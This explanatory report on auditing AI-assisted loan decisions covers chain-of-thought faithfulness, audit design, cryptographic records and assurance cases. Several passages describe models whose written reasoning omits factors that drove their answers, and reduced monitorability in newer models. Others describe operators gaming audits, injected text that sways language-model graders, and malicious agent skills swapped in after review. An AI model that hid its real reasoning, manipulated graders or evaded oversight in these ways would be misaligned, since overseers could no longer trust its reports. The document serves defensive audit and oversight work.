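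The result may not extend beyond yes-or-no questions about tidy records either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended tasks, and the explanations of two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After training to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. A language model used as a predictor may also ignore the explanation and predict the answer from the file. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this problem.

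### When the model cannot do without its reasoning

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the omissions. Some argue that an explanation that leaves out real influences is unsafe as evidence, however sensible it looks. Others, including Emmons and colleagues in 2025, reply that most of the failures occurred on questions the model could answer without reasoning. In those cases, the chain of thought can be a justification for an answer the model already had. If a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write them down, and a reader can follow them.

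Evidence supports the second view. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, readers of the chain of thought almost always detected what they were looking for. Other researchers found that reading it reliably exposed models that cheated on coding tasks.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument directly. They chose hard tasks, such as picking one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record, and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then deleted one fact at a time and compared how often the model gave the correct answer. If *p*₁ is the rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least

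R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the answers in question.

Suppose the bank's model refuses an application in 80% of runs when the file includes a short stay at an address, and in 60% when it doesn't. R is then 20/80, so the stay influenced at least a quarter of the refusals in runs that included it. If the model's stated reasoning mentions the stay in only 5% of all refusals in those runs, it discloses the influence in at most a fifth of the cases where it occurred.

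The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct thyroid diagnoses that required reasoning, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's chains of thought almost never included either as a factor.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether facts such as the patient's sex affected the answer only at the end, after the model had done the hard part in writing. They inserted each fact only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which the facts changed without being mentioned in it.

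These results refute the claim that necessary reasoning is always informative, at least for the models tested, which had no more than 31 billion parameters. They don't refute the narrower claim of Bürger and colleagues, who expect the text to become reliable when the model has to spend several consecutive steps on the factor in question. For example, a model needs several steps to add up five payslips, and a reader would probably see them in the text. But a reference to an applicant's religion can lead the model to judge a debt ratio slightly more harshly without any such steps.

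The bank also can't easily show that its model needed to reason. With only two possible recommendations, a model that answers without reasoning has a good chance of giving either, so few loan files would meet the 1% condition. Like the religion test, R describes many runs together, so it can't identify which refusals the address influenced. The expert can therefore use anything the reasoning mentions as a lead, but he can't infer from an omission that a fact played no part.

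Newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect its behaviour from evidence such as its chain of thought.

### Evidence from inside the model

An expert with access to a model's weights can look for influences that the text leaves out. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on a model that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The probes predicted quite accurately whether the reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a flaw. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had just read.

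To test whether the activations mattered, the researchers removed the part that the probe used to identify flaws. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Removing a random part changed it in five to 11 cases, so there is only modest evidence of an effect. In a second study, models changed their answers to factual questions after a hint from an authority. Seven analyses did not reveal a compact mechanism behind these changes. Li and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the reasoning was unfaithful, since the computation may be spread across the network.

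An attribution graph traces how the words of one prompt activate features inside the network and how those features lead to the answer. To build one, researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to read. For a loan application, the graph might show a path from the applicant's religion to the recommendation. Because the graph describes the approximation, it can misrepresent the original model, so researchers have to confirm each important path by strengthening or weakening its features in the original. SHAP's scores for internal features did poorly when checked against this kind of intervention.

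Evidence from the model's internals is therefore another explanation to test. The bank also cannot obtain such evidence, because it has no access to its provider's weights.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who relies on a chain of thought should list each step of the argument and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For file 48,214, the bank could mark "we hold the full chain of thought" as supported. Unless it has run tests, it would have to mark "the chain of thought reflects the computation" as assumed.

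### Sound reasoning and genuine sources

Some systems check whether reasoning is correct, which is different from checking whether it is faithful. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of auditors that splits a chain of thought into segments. Computer programs, language models and human experts then vote on the segments.

A model's chain of thought can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a 58-year-old man has high blood pressure and diabetes, and a standard score for stroke risk gives him one point for each condition. Two chains of thought both reach the correct total of 2. One applies all eight rules to the right entries in his record. The other skips an age rule and infers the high blood pressure from a kidney measurement instead of reading the diagnosis in the notes. Anyone who checks only the total would accept both, although the second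 method would miss high blood pressure in a patient with healthy kidneys.

Checking each step exposes the faulty method, but it can't establish that the correct chain of thought is faithful. A model might recognise a typical patient with a score of 2 and then write eight checks to match that score. The faulty chain of thought may accurately describe what the model did, in which case it is more useful to an investigator than the correct one because it reveals the error.

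Judging whether reasoning is sound is hard by itself. Li and colleagues had three language models grade security analyses by three models, giving the graders the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The graders marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three accepted a claim that certain hidden characters would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same character.

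Citations can mislead in the same way. The reasoning in file 48,214 cites the 40% limit in the lending policy, and the policy does contain that limit. The citation supports the recommendation, but the model may have reached the recommendation on other grounds and then found a paragraph to support it. A reader can use a retrieval log to confirm that the model received the paragraph before it answered, but not that the paragraph affected the answer.

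The expert can test the source by giving the model a copy of the policy with a limit of 50%, which the applicant's 45% would satisfy, and running the file again several times. If the recommendation usually changes to approval, the paragraph influenced it. If the model keeps recommending refusal and cites a different paragraph each time, the policy was probably not the reason. As in the deletion tests, a second reason that is enough for refusal, such as a missed repayment, can hide the policy's influence, so he should also run the file with both removed.

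## Auditing an operator who knows it is being audited

The expert's tests on file 48,214 work only if the bank gives him the model, prompt and policy it uses for real applicants. Auditors have the same problem on a larger scale, because the operator usually knows they are coming. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulatory practice requires auditors to announce audits in advance. The bank then has time to set up a better system than the one it normally uses, pick a flattering sample of files, or prepare answers to the questions it expects.

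Volkswagen engineered cars that detected test conditions and kept to the emission rules only during the test, as Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) recall in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Something similar may have happened when independent scientists worked with Meta to study whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm polarises people. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that critics later found the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. The results may therefore not describe the algorithm people normally used, although the difference doesn't show that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

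*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Reuters report with stronger evidence of intent. Meta's Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made the library look free of scams to the regulators and spared Meta the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

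### Drawing a sample the bank cannot prepare

An auditor can examine only some of the bank's 100,000 decisions. Suppose a share *p* of them is faulty, for example because the letter gives the wrong reason. A randomly drawn decision is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

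If 1% of decisions are faulty and the auditor draws 299 at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95%. If he finds no fault in the 299, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions are faulty, though several hundred letters could still be wrong.

The same sample almost never finds a falsified record if there is only one. A sample of 299 files from 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of including any particular file, and the auditor would have to examine 95,000 files to raise that chance to 95%. Hash checks are better because a computer can run them on every entry, but they miss a record that was false when the bank sealed it. Finding such a record usually takes someone who knows the truth, like the applicant in file 48,213. The auditor should examine complaints as well, but count them separately, since they don't show how common a fault is.

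A sample of the whole log can also miss faults in a small group. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants recently arrived from abroad, and 10% of their letters are wrong. Those 200 faulty files are 0.2% of the log, so a general sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one. If the auditor samples only this group, 29 files are enough for a 95% chance.

These figures assume that the bank doesn't choose the sample. Lafargue and colleagues tested what a dishonest operator could achieve by choosing it. They measured disparate impact, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable outcomes divided by the higher. A value of 1 means equal treatment, and regulators often require at least 0.8. Their program slightly changes the mix of records to improve the ratio, then draws samples until one passes seven statistical tests of whether it resembles the full data.

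On an artificial dataset about bank-account fraud, the true ratio was 0.35. By choosing 10% of the records, the program could produce a sample that had a ratio of 1 and passed every test. When it chose 20% of the records, the highest undetected ratio was 0.80. This dataset was unusually easy to manipulate because only about 1% of its records had the outcome in question, so a few changes were enough. In four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample reached 0.8. The experiment assumes that the operator knows which tests the supervisor will run. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use large samples and several different tests, and avoid letting the operator choose the sample.

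Even a random sample is worthless if the bank learns which files the auditor has drawn while it can still change them. It could correct those 299 files and leave the rest alone. The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. The bank gives the outside witness a signed log head. The entries contain hashes of the payslips, letters and model versions, so this fixes those too.
2. A random number is then drawn that neither the bank nor the auditor controls, such as the result of a public lottery that they named beforehand.
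3. A published program turns the number into 299 positions in the log.
4. The bank hands over those files with their inclusion proofs, and the auditor counts any file it can't produce as a fault.

If the positions were calculated from the log's root, without the lottery, the bank could change a harmless detail, such as a salt, and see which files the new root selected. If 1% of the files are faulty, about one sample in 20 contains no fault, so the bank would need about 20 attempts to find a clean one.

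### When the auditor can only ask questions

An auditor without a copy of the model can send it real or invented applications and study the answers. Most research on this kind of audit is about whether an operator can hide a gap between two groups' approval rates.

The operator may answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) points out that a random sample measures the current model well but does little to restrict the next one. Suppose there are only 200 possible applications from recent arrivals. The auditor sends a random 100, the bank approves 50, and the auditor estimates an approval rate of 50%. The bank can then switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 but refuses everyone else. The true rate is now 25%, and repeating the same questions would not reveal the change.

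Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same gap. The auditor has to know what type of model the company uses, for example that its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and can then choose each question to rule out as many remaining models as possible. Yan and Zhang prove that one such strategy needs the fewest questions in the worst case, but it takes too much computation to use. Their practical version needs somewhat more questions.

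For flexible models, careful choice of questions doesn't help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy does better than random sampling. The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 before the audit, a range of 2. Afterwards the range is

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀),

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about. If he has asked about 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8.

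Real models are less flexible than that. On two of three datasets, the most accurate settings also left little room for manipulation, so an operator that only wants an accurate model is fairly easy to audit. A dishonest operator can choose more flexible settings. For models made up of many trees, like the bank's, this reduced accuracy by less than 1% on all three datasets. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the right to ask questions. In the loan case, a commitment to the model file would solve this particular problem, because the auditor could check later that the bank still uses the same trees.

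An operator can also lie during the audit by giving the auditor different answers than it gives customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether an auditor can detect this from prior knowledge of the task. The auditor can't if the operator knows what the auditor expects, because the operator can then choose answers that look both fair and normal. They therefore suggest that the auditor secretly collect cases with known outcomes and suspect the operator if its answers are wrong too often.

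They tested this on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Operators could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. In the smile-detection task, they could no longer hide any unfairness once the audit was large enough. On the other tasks, they could still hide some in audits of up to 5,000 questions. Smiles are easy to recognise, so a model that hasn't been tampered with rarely makes mistakes, and false answers stand out. Loan default is much harder to predict, so the bank's auditor would probably have to tolerate many errors and could miss falsified answers among them.

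An operator needs very few false answers to pass a test. Suppose an auditor sends a bank 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows the groups' approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. If the bank's true gap on these applications is 11 points, it can pass by changing two answers, because each change moves one group's approval rate by half a point.

The auditor can catch this with canaries, which are applications whose real answers he already knows. In the loan case, he could get them from applicants who show him their letters. If the operator changes *m* of *n* answers, and there are *k* canaries that it fails to recognise with probability *q*, the chance of detection is

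1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With two changes in 400, 20 canaries and *q* = 1, that is only about 10%.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding which answers the auditor reads, so that a bank trying to deceive him has to falsify more of them. The bank might have to answer 8,000 applications, of which the auditor reads only 400. The bank first sends him a digest of all its answers, so it can't change them later. He then retrieves the 400 answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone fetch a record without the database's owner learning which one.

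Suppose the bank approves about half of all applicants. The gap in a random 400 typically differs by about five percentage points from the gap in the full 8,000. To be 95% sure of passing, the bank would have to reduce the full gap from 11 points to about two. That takes about 360 false answers, or 4.5% of the total, and 20 canaries would then expose the bank about 60% of the time. The method requires no change to the model, but somebody must have the power to make the bank take part.

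### Auditing the same bank repeatedly

A single audit provides little evidence about the following year, but a predictable series of audits gives a company new opportunities to misreport. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that submits 12 reports, of which an auditor checks every third. If the company knows the schedule, it can report honestly in those four rounds and overstate its results by five percentage points in the other eight without the auditor ever seeing a discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random helps only if the dates are kept secret from the company.

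The company can also base its report on fewer cases. The auditor has to allow for chance, and in the simulation he accepts a difference of up to

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the reported rate and *n* the number of cases, plus any tolerance that the regulator grants. For an approval rate of 40%, this allows three points with 1,000 cases but almost ten with 100. A five-point overstatement would therefore pass in the smaller report. Burnat and Davidson suggest rejecting reports based on too few cases, and auditing every later round once a discrepancy appears. The latter doesn't catch a company that is honest whenever it expects an audit. The simulation compares audit rules, but it doesn't show how often real companies do any of this.

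### What each level of access could reveal

How much an auditor can rule out depends on what he can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The levels weren't designed for banks, but they can be applied to the loan case:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find at the bank | What he could still miss |
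|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; questions to the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | A longer stay at the address reverses the refusal, but the letter cites debts | A special model that answers only the auditor |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | The language model that writes the letters never receives the trees' calculation | Refusals that staff discarded before logging |
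| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The credit bureau's invoices cover 300 more applications than the log | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | A second log that the bank keeps for auditors | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

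An audit at the lowest level could reveal the fault in file 48,213 if the bank answers honestly. The higher levels are mainly useful when the bank might be dishonest. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, he also checks that the model he examines is the one in use. He could do this with identity tests such as *KBF* (2026), which flagged 12 of 42 model services on eleven reseller platforms. But he still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving him. According to Brundage and colleagues, only an AAL-4 audit can rule out serious deception.

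They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, an AAL-2 audit a million or more, and audits at the upper two levels several million a year. These figures are for developers of large AI models, so an audit of one credit model might cost much less. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 fully achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

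Even a thorough audit can mislead if it covers the wrong part of the system or if the system later changes. An auditor might approve the bank's trees without looking at the language model that reads the payslips. Or he might examine both, and the bank might change the prompt the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that an audit's conclusions list their assumptions and expire when any assumption no longer holds. For the bank, the assumptions could include the hashes of the model, prompts and cut-offs, so that anyone could tell when the conclusions had expired.

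European law requires outside audits of only some operators. As Burnat and Davidson describe the rules, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, while Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems themselves after release. A bank that built its own credit model would fall under Article 72, so it would collect the evidence about its own system.

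### Checking the checkers

Auditors who must read thousands of letters may use a language model to grade them. Li and colleagues found that such a grader makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. It also reads whatever text the operator puts in the file, so the bank could add "An independent reviewer has confirmed these reasons" to every letter, and the grader might treat that as evidence. A hidden instruction to give full marks could work the same way as the fraudster's instructions in the payslip.

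An operator that knows the scoring rule can also look for wording that scores better. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that does this after the auditor publishes the rule and pass mark. For example, "I hate women" and "I despise women" express the same hatred, but an automated scorer may rate them differently. The platform can then promote whichever version scores better without reducing the harm.

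The auditor can reduce these risks by giving the grader only the reasons stated in each letter and the results of re-running the model. He can reword some letters and check that their grades stay the same. He should also mix in letters that he knows to be wrong. If the grader catches 15 of 20, it finds about 75% of faults, and he needs a sample of about 398 letters instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty letter when 1% are faulty.

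Human reviewers may accept the machine's answer, as the Post Office did with Horizon's figures. In the bank, a reviewer who sees a score of 11.8% before opening the file may look only for reasons to refuse. If reviewers agree with the model in 98% of cases, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading the files.

The auditor can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them closed files with deliberately wrong scores. If they accept 18 of 20 wrong scores, their review isn't a useful check. The bank can make reviewers more independent by having them record a verdict before they see the score. The log should store that verdict and the final one, so that an auditor can see how often the score changed a reviewer's mind.

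An auditor whom the bank chooses and pays may prefer not to find problems, because a critical report could lose him next year's contract. Kim and colleagues prefer outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest than internal ones, but an outside assessor whom the bank pays still has one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

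They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The report doesn't measure how much each recommendation would improve audits. Some of its writers work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may benefit if audits become more common, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. For the bank, the banking supervisor could choose the auditor and pay him from a levy on all banks. After he submits his report, a second auditor could re-examine a random tenth of his files, so he can't know in advance which conclusions someone will check.

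## Joining the checks and verifying one contested decision

An auditor can find that the bank's log is intact, its credit model is properly signed and its explanation method is sound, and still not know whether all three belong to the same decision. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) therefore calls for cryptographic tools that link each stage of a pipeline to the next. *Laminator* (2024) makes a similar point about trusted hardware, where an attestation that a model turned one input into one output may be of little use until somebody connects it to attestations of how the model was trained and tested.

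### Gaps between sound records

The simplest gap is an unchecked model name. Beshane's prototype, for example, accepts whatever name the calling program supplies. If the bank's software still writes "credit model 4.1" after an engineer has installed version 4.2, the bank gets a valid signature on a statement that names the wrong version.

The running version can also differ from the approved one because somebody changed it after the review. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, studied this problem in "skills", which are packages of instructions and small programs that a language-model agent loads when it needs them. The bank might load a skill for reading foreign payslips. Its developer could submit a harmless version for review and replace it afterwards. The researchers built SIGIL to prevent this:

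1. The developer submits the skill with a list of the tools and data it needs.
2. At least five auditors examine it and vote. Auditors with a better record have more weight.
3. A tamper-evident registry stores the approved skill or its hash, together with the permissions and the audit report.
4. When the agent requests the skill, a loader checks it against the registry before any of its text reaches the language model. The agent has no other way to load it.

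Shen and colleagues altered 50 approved skills in five ways each, and the loader rejected all 250 altered copies. Fetching and checking a skill took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry.

The loader guarantees only that the agent gets what the auditors approved. The researchers' combination of six scanning methods still missed 1.5% of malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of harmless ones. Scanner results also influenced the labels in the test set, so the real error rates may be higher. The AI provider runs the loader, and SIGIL assumes that nobody replaces it, so SIGIL can't protect the bank from the provider.

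Two approved skills can also be harmful together. Suppose both may look up exchange rates, but one may also read payslips and the other may also send email. An agent with both skills could email a payslip to a stranger. SIGIL lets the pair use only the permissions they share, here looking up exchange rates, unless the user allows more. This stopped about 90% of such attacks in the tests, but it doesn't stop one skill from misleading the model about another.

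An explanation can be genuine but belong to the wrong case, for example if the bank attaches the LIME output for file 48,212 to file 48,213. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar swaps in the records of agents that answer questions with citations. When the citation and the log of the run were separate records, a checker detected only 18% of the claims that the researchers had moved. Adding the same run number to both raised this to 23%. The researchers then hashed the claim, its position in the answer, the cited passage, the source's version and the log of the run into one value, and detection rose to 99%.

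The combined hash doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. A simple check that counts shared words accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to fool it. Such a check could accept "the applicant's debts are below the limit" when the source contains "the applicant's debts are above the limit". A better check still accepted 7% of unsupported claims.

Linking the records also can't correct what went wrong before the first hash, such as a discarded refusal or a forged payslip. FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), tracks individual data samples from preprocessing to prediction, but it does not address operators who suppress logging before the system commits to a record.

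### One record for the whole decision

The closest published template is the "attested evaluation bundle" in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. It contains hashes of the original application, the cleaned text, the model's full input and the output. A trusted execution environment signs these together with a timestamp and a measurement of the model, scoring rules and prompt.

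The bank needs a longer record because each refusal involves three computations: extracting the figures, scoring them and drafting the letter. The record has to show that the trees scored the same figures that were extracted from the documents, and that the letter was drafted for that score.

| Field | Contents for file 48,213 | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | The number on the applicant's receipt | The receipt and the letter |
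| Documents | Hashes of the uploaded files and of the text taken from them | The applicant's copies and the language model's input |
| Figures | 42% debt share, four months at the address, and the other inputs | The language model's output and the trees' input |
| Models and settings | Hash of the signed manifest, the provider's model version, the seeds | The versions that the bank approved |
| Result | 14%, refused | The trees' output and the 12% cut-off |
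| Execution evidence | What an expert needs for a re-run, or an attestation or proof | The documents, figures, models, settings and outputs above |
| Explanation | The method, its settings and the reasons it produced, or "none" | The figures, model and score it explains |
| Letter | Hashes of the drafting prompt and the finished letter | The explanation and the applicant's copy |
| Review | "None, score above 12%" | The cut-offs; for borderline files, a signed verdict on this result |
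| Log position | Entry number and inclusion proof | The combined hash of all the fields above |
| Witness's receipt | The log head that the witness stored that night | The root that the inclusion proof leads to |

The bank salts and hashes each of the first nine fields and hashes the results together:

*J* = H(case ∥ documents ∥ figures ∥ models ∥ result ∥ evidence ∥ explanation ∥ letter ∥ review)

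The bank logs the hash *J*. *J* doesn't cover the log position or the witness's receipt because they don't exist until the bank has logged *J*. If somebody later moves an explanation from another file into this one, *J* no longer matches. *J* will still match if the bank attached the wrong explanation before computing it, so the verifier also has to compare the fields with each other.

The execution evidence needs the most detail. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes one attestation that covers the model, the rules that filter or steer its output, the sampling settings, the serving code and the time. *EigenAI* (2026) also records the type of GPU, since a different type can change the output text. Some providers send different requests to different models, so the bank needs to know which model answered this request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts"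 for that purpose.

The explanation and the letter have separate fields so that nobody mistakes generated text for the credit model's own output. For the same reason, *CredWise* (2026), a system for assessing credit risk, gives the reviewer the predicted probability and SHAP values, the relevant policy text and the generated summary as separate items.

The bank should also date the facts it uses. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), which deals with decisions about merchants, proposes that the operator record when a fact was true, when it retrieved the fact and when it made the decision. A debt share of 42% that was correct in March might be out of date by May. If the bank later changes its decision, it adds a new record that refers to the original, and both stay in the log.

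### From the letter back to the payslip

Suppose the bank kept such a record for file 48,213. The applicant's expert starts with the letter, because the bank can't change her copy, and works backwards.

1. **The letter.** He hashes her copy with the salt that the bank supplies, and it matches the record. The bank logged the letter she received.
2. **The log.** He checks the bank's signature on her receipt, recomputes *J* and follows the inclusion proof to the root that the witness stored on the night of the refusal. Nobody has changed the record since. The computing time is negligible. In Beshane's tests, an inclusion proof took 4 microseconds to check and a signature 26.
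3. **The decision.** The score of 14% is above the 12% cut-off in the signed manifest, so the bank followed its own rule, and the rule required no review.
4. **The model.** The stored trees match the approved manifest. He runs them on the recorded figures and gets 14%.
5. **The explanation.** This field contains "none", and the drafting prompt includes the file and the outcome but nothing from the trees. His test of the debt share and the address again shows that the letter omits the reason that mattered.
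6. **The figures.** He reads the extracted text himself and also arrives at 42% and four months.
7. **The documents.** He hashes the applicant's copy of her payslip, and it does not match the record.

The last result looks like evidence of tampering. The bank's archived payslip does match the record with the same salt, so the salt is right and the two files differ by at least one byte. The mismatch doesn't show who changed a file or whether the change affected the decision.

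The record also has a hash of the text that the bank's conversion program took from the payslip. The expert runs that program on the applicant's copy and gets the same hash, so the language model would have received the same text from either file. The applicant then tells him that she downloaded the payslip again last week. Her employer's website had put a new date in the file's hidden data.

If the texts had also differed, for example with an income of 2,040 euros in one and 2,400 in the other, three explanations would remain. The bank might have altered its copy before logging it, the applicant might have altered hers, or the employer might have issued a correction. A receipt with the hash of the uploaded file would show which version the bank received, and the employer could confirm the correct amount.

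The failure at step 5 is more serious because the expert can repeat it with the approved model. The failure proves that lower debts alone would not have got her the loan, but not that the bank meant to deceive her, that the model discriminates or that the refusal broke the bank's rules. The bank owes her a correct letter, but under its current policy it would still refuse the loan.

A check of the facts in the letter would have missed this, because the debt share is in fact 42%. *Pramana* (2026) proposes this kind of check, in which lenders link every reason for a refusal to source data so that the customer or a regulator can check it again.

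### Combining the remaining doubt

The expert's checks concern one file, while an auditor's sample supports statements about the whole year. Suppose an auditor has 95% confidence in each of three statements:

- Fewer than 1% of the letters omit the main reason.
- Fewer than 1% of the recorded incomes differ from the payslips.
- Fewer than 1% of the letters came from a model other than the one named.

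Each of the three statements has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%, and lower if the errors sometimes coincide. All three are therefore correct with at least 85% confidence. The fault rates add up in the same way, so up to 3% of files could have at least one of the faults.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this the sum of doubts. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the doubts about *n* statements, then

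confidence in all of them ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

Another method multiplies the confidences, giving 0.95³, or 85.7%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. Summing the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the errors are related.

The more components an argument has, the more confidence each one needs for the whole argument to reach a given level. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in each component. For the auditor's three statements, 95% overall requires 98.3% in each, which raises the size of the fault-free sample needed from 299 files to 408.

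Some quantities need other rules. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, attaches machine-readable claims to the hashes of datasets and models, and calculates new claims when someone combines them. In one example, merging 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate gives a dataset that is 92% accurate. That average is correct for a document chosen at random from the merged dataset, but for someone who asks only about the 2,000 added documents, the accuracy is 80%.

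For two models that vote, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores as a cautious estimate. The bank can't apply that rule to consecutive steps, because if one step is right in 80% of cases and the next in 60%, both may be right in only 40%.

None of these calculations can correct a false input. Suppose the applicant had lived at her address for three years, but her lease showed only its latest renewal, four months ago. The hashes would match, the re-run would give 14% and an accurate explanation would cite the short stay. Somebody has to compare the figure with a source outside the pipeline, such as a population register or the applicant herself. She could have spotted the mistake if her letter had cited four months at her address, but not if it had cited her debts instead.

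### Choosing checks by stakes and suspect

The bank doesn't need the most resource-intensive evidence for every decision. *EigenAI* accepts results by default and re-executes only those that somebody disputes. The bank can do the same if it has stored the seeds, settings and hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* suggests lighter checks for small grants and full attestation for large ones.

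The table shows that the suspected party matters as much as the amount of money. The costs in the table come from the tests and estimates already described and from measurements by Hu and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues.

| Decision and main suspect | Suitable checks | Known cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 200-euro overdraft; honest mistakes | Joined record, signed model, tests on a sample of letters | Under 1 millisecond to create and check a joined receipt; 16 milliseconds to save a log entry to disk | A dishonest bank could rewrite the log |
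| A 12,000-euro loan; an insider | Outside witness, personal signing keys, a hash check whenever a component loads | 97 milliseconds to seal 100,000 entries; 52 to 158 milliseconds to load a component | Someone enters a false figure before it is logged |
| A 12,000-euro loan; the provider | Token-DiFR on stored letters if an expert has the weights and seeds; *API-TAIL* if he has only the weights; otherwise text-only tests | Under 16 US cents for an *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests | A close relative of the named model passes the statistical tests |
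| A 12,000-euro loan; the bank itself | Receipts for applicants, comparison with the credit bureau's invoices, an expert's re-run, tests of the explanation | The expert's time; 299 faultless files for 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty | The documents are false, or the one faulty file is outside the sample |
| Benefit payments for a whole country; the operator and provider together | All of these, with proofs or attestation on a third party's hardware, and unannounced audits | 1% to 3% of throughput with well-configured trusted hardware; an estimated 16 to 24 seconds of GPU time to prove 1,000 tokens from an open-weight model; several million dollars a year for the strictest audits of large AI developers | An unknown method of evasion, or an unfair policy that everyone follows correctly |

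The figures come from different machines, models and organisations, so they can't be combined into a budget, but they show that keeping a good record costs very little compared with a full audit. Finding the fault in file 48,213 also required no advanced cryptography.

### Writing the result as an assurance case

An assurance case sets out why somebody should believe a claim. DNV's *AssuranceOps* compares it to a case in court, with a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a search for "defeaters", which are doubts and objections that could overturn the claim. Writing down defeaters makes it harder for people to notice only the evidence that suits them.

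Suppose the bank claims that it handled file 48,213 correctly and gave the applicant the main reason for the refusal. The expert can divide this into five smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Any change would alter *J* and the log's root | *J*, the inclusion proof and the witness's receipt | The bank and the witness may have colluded |
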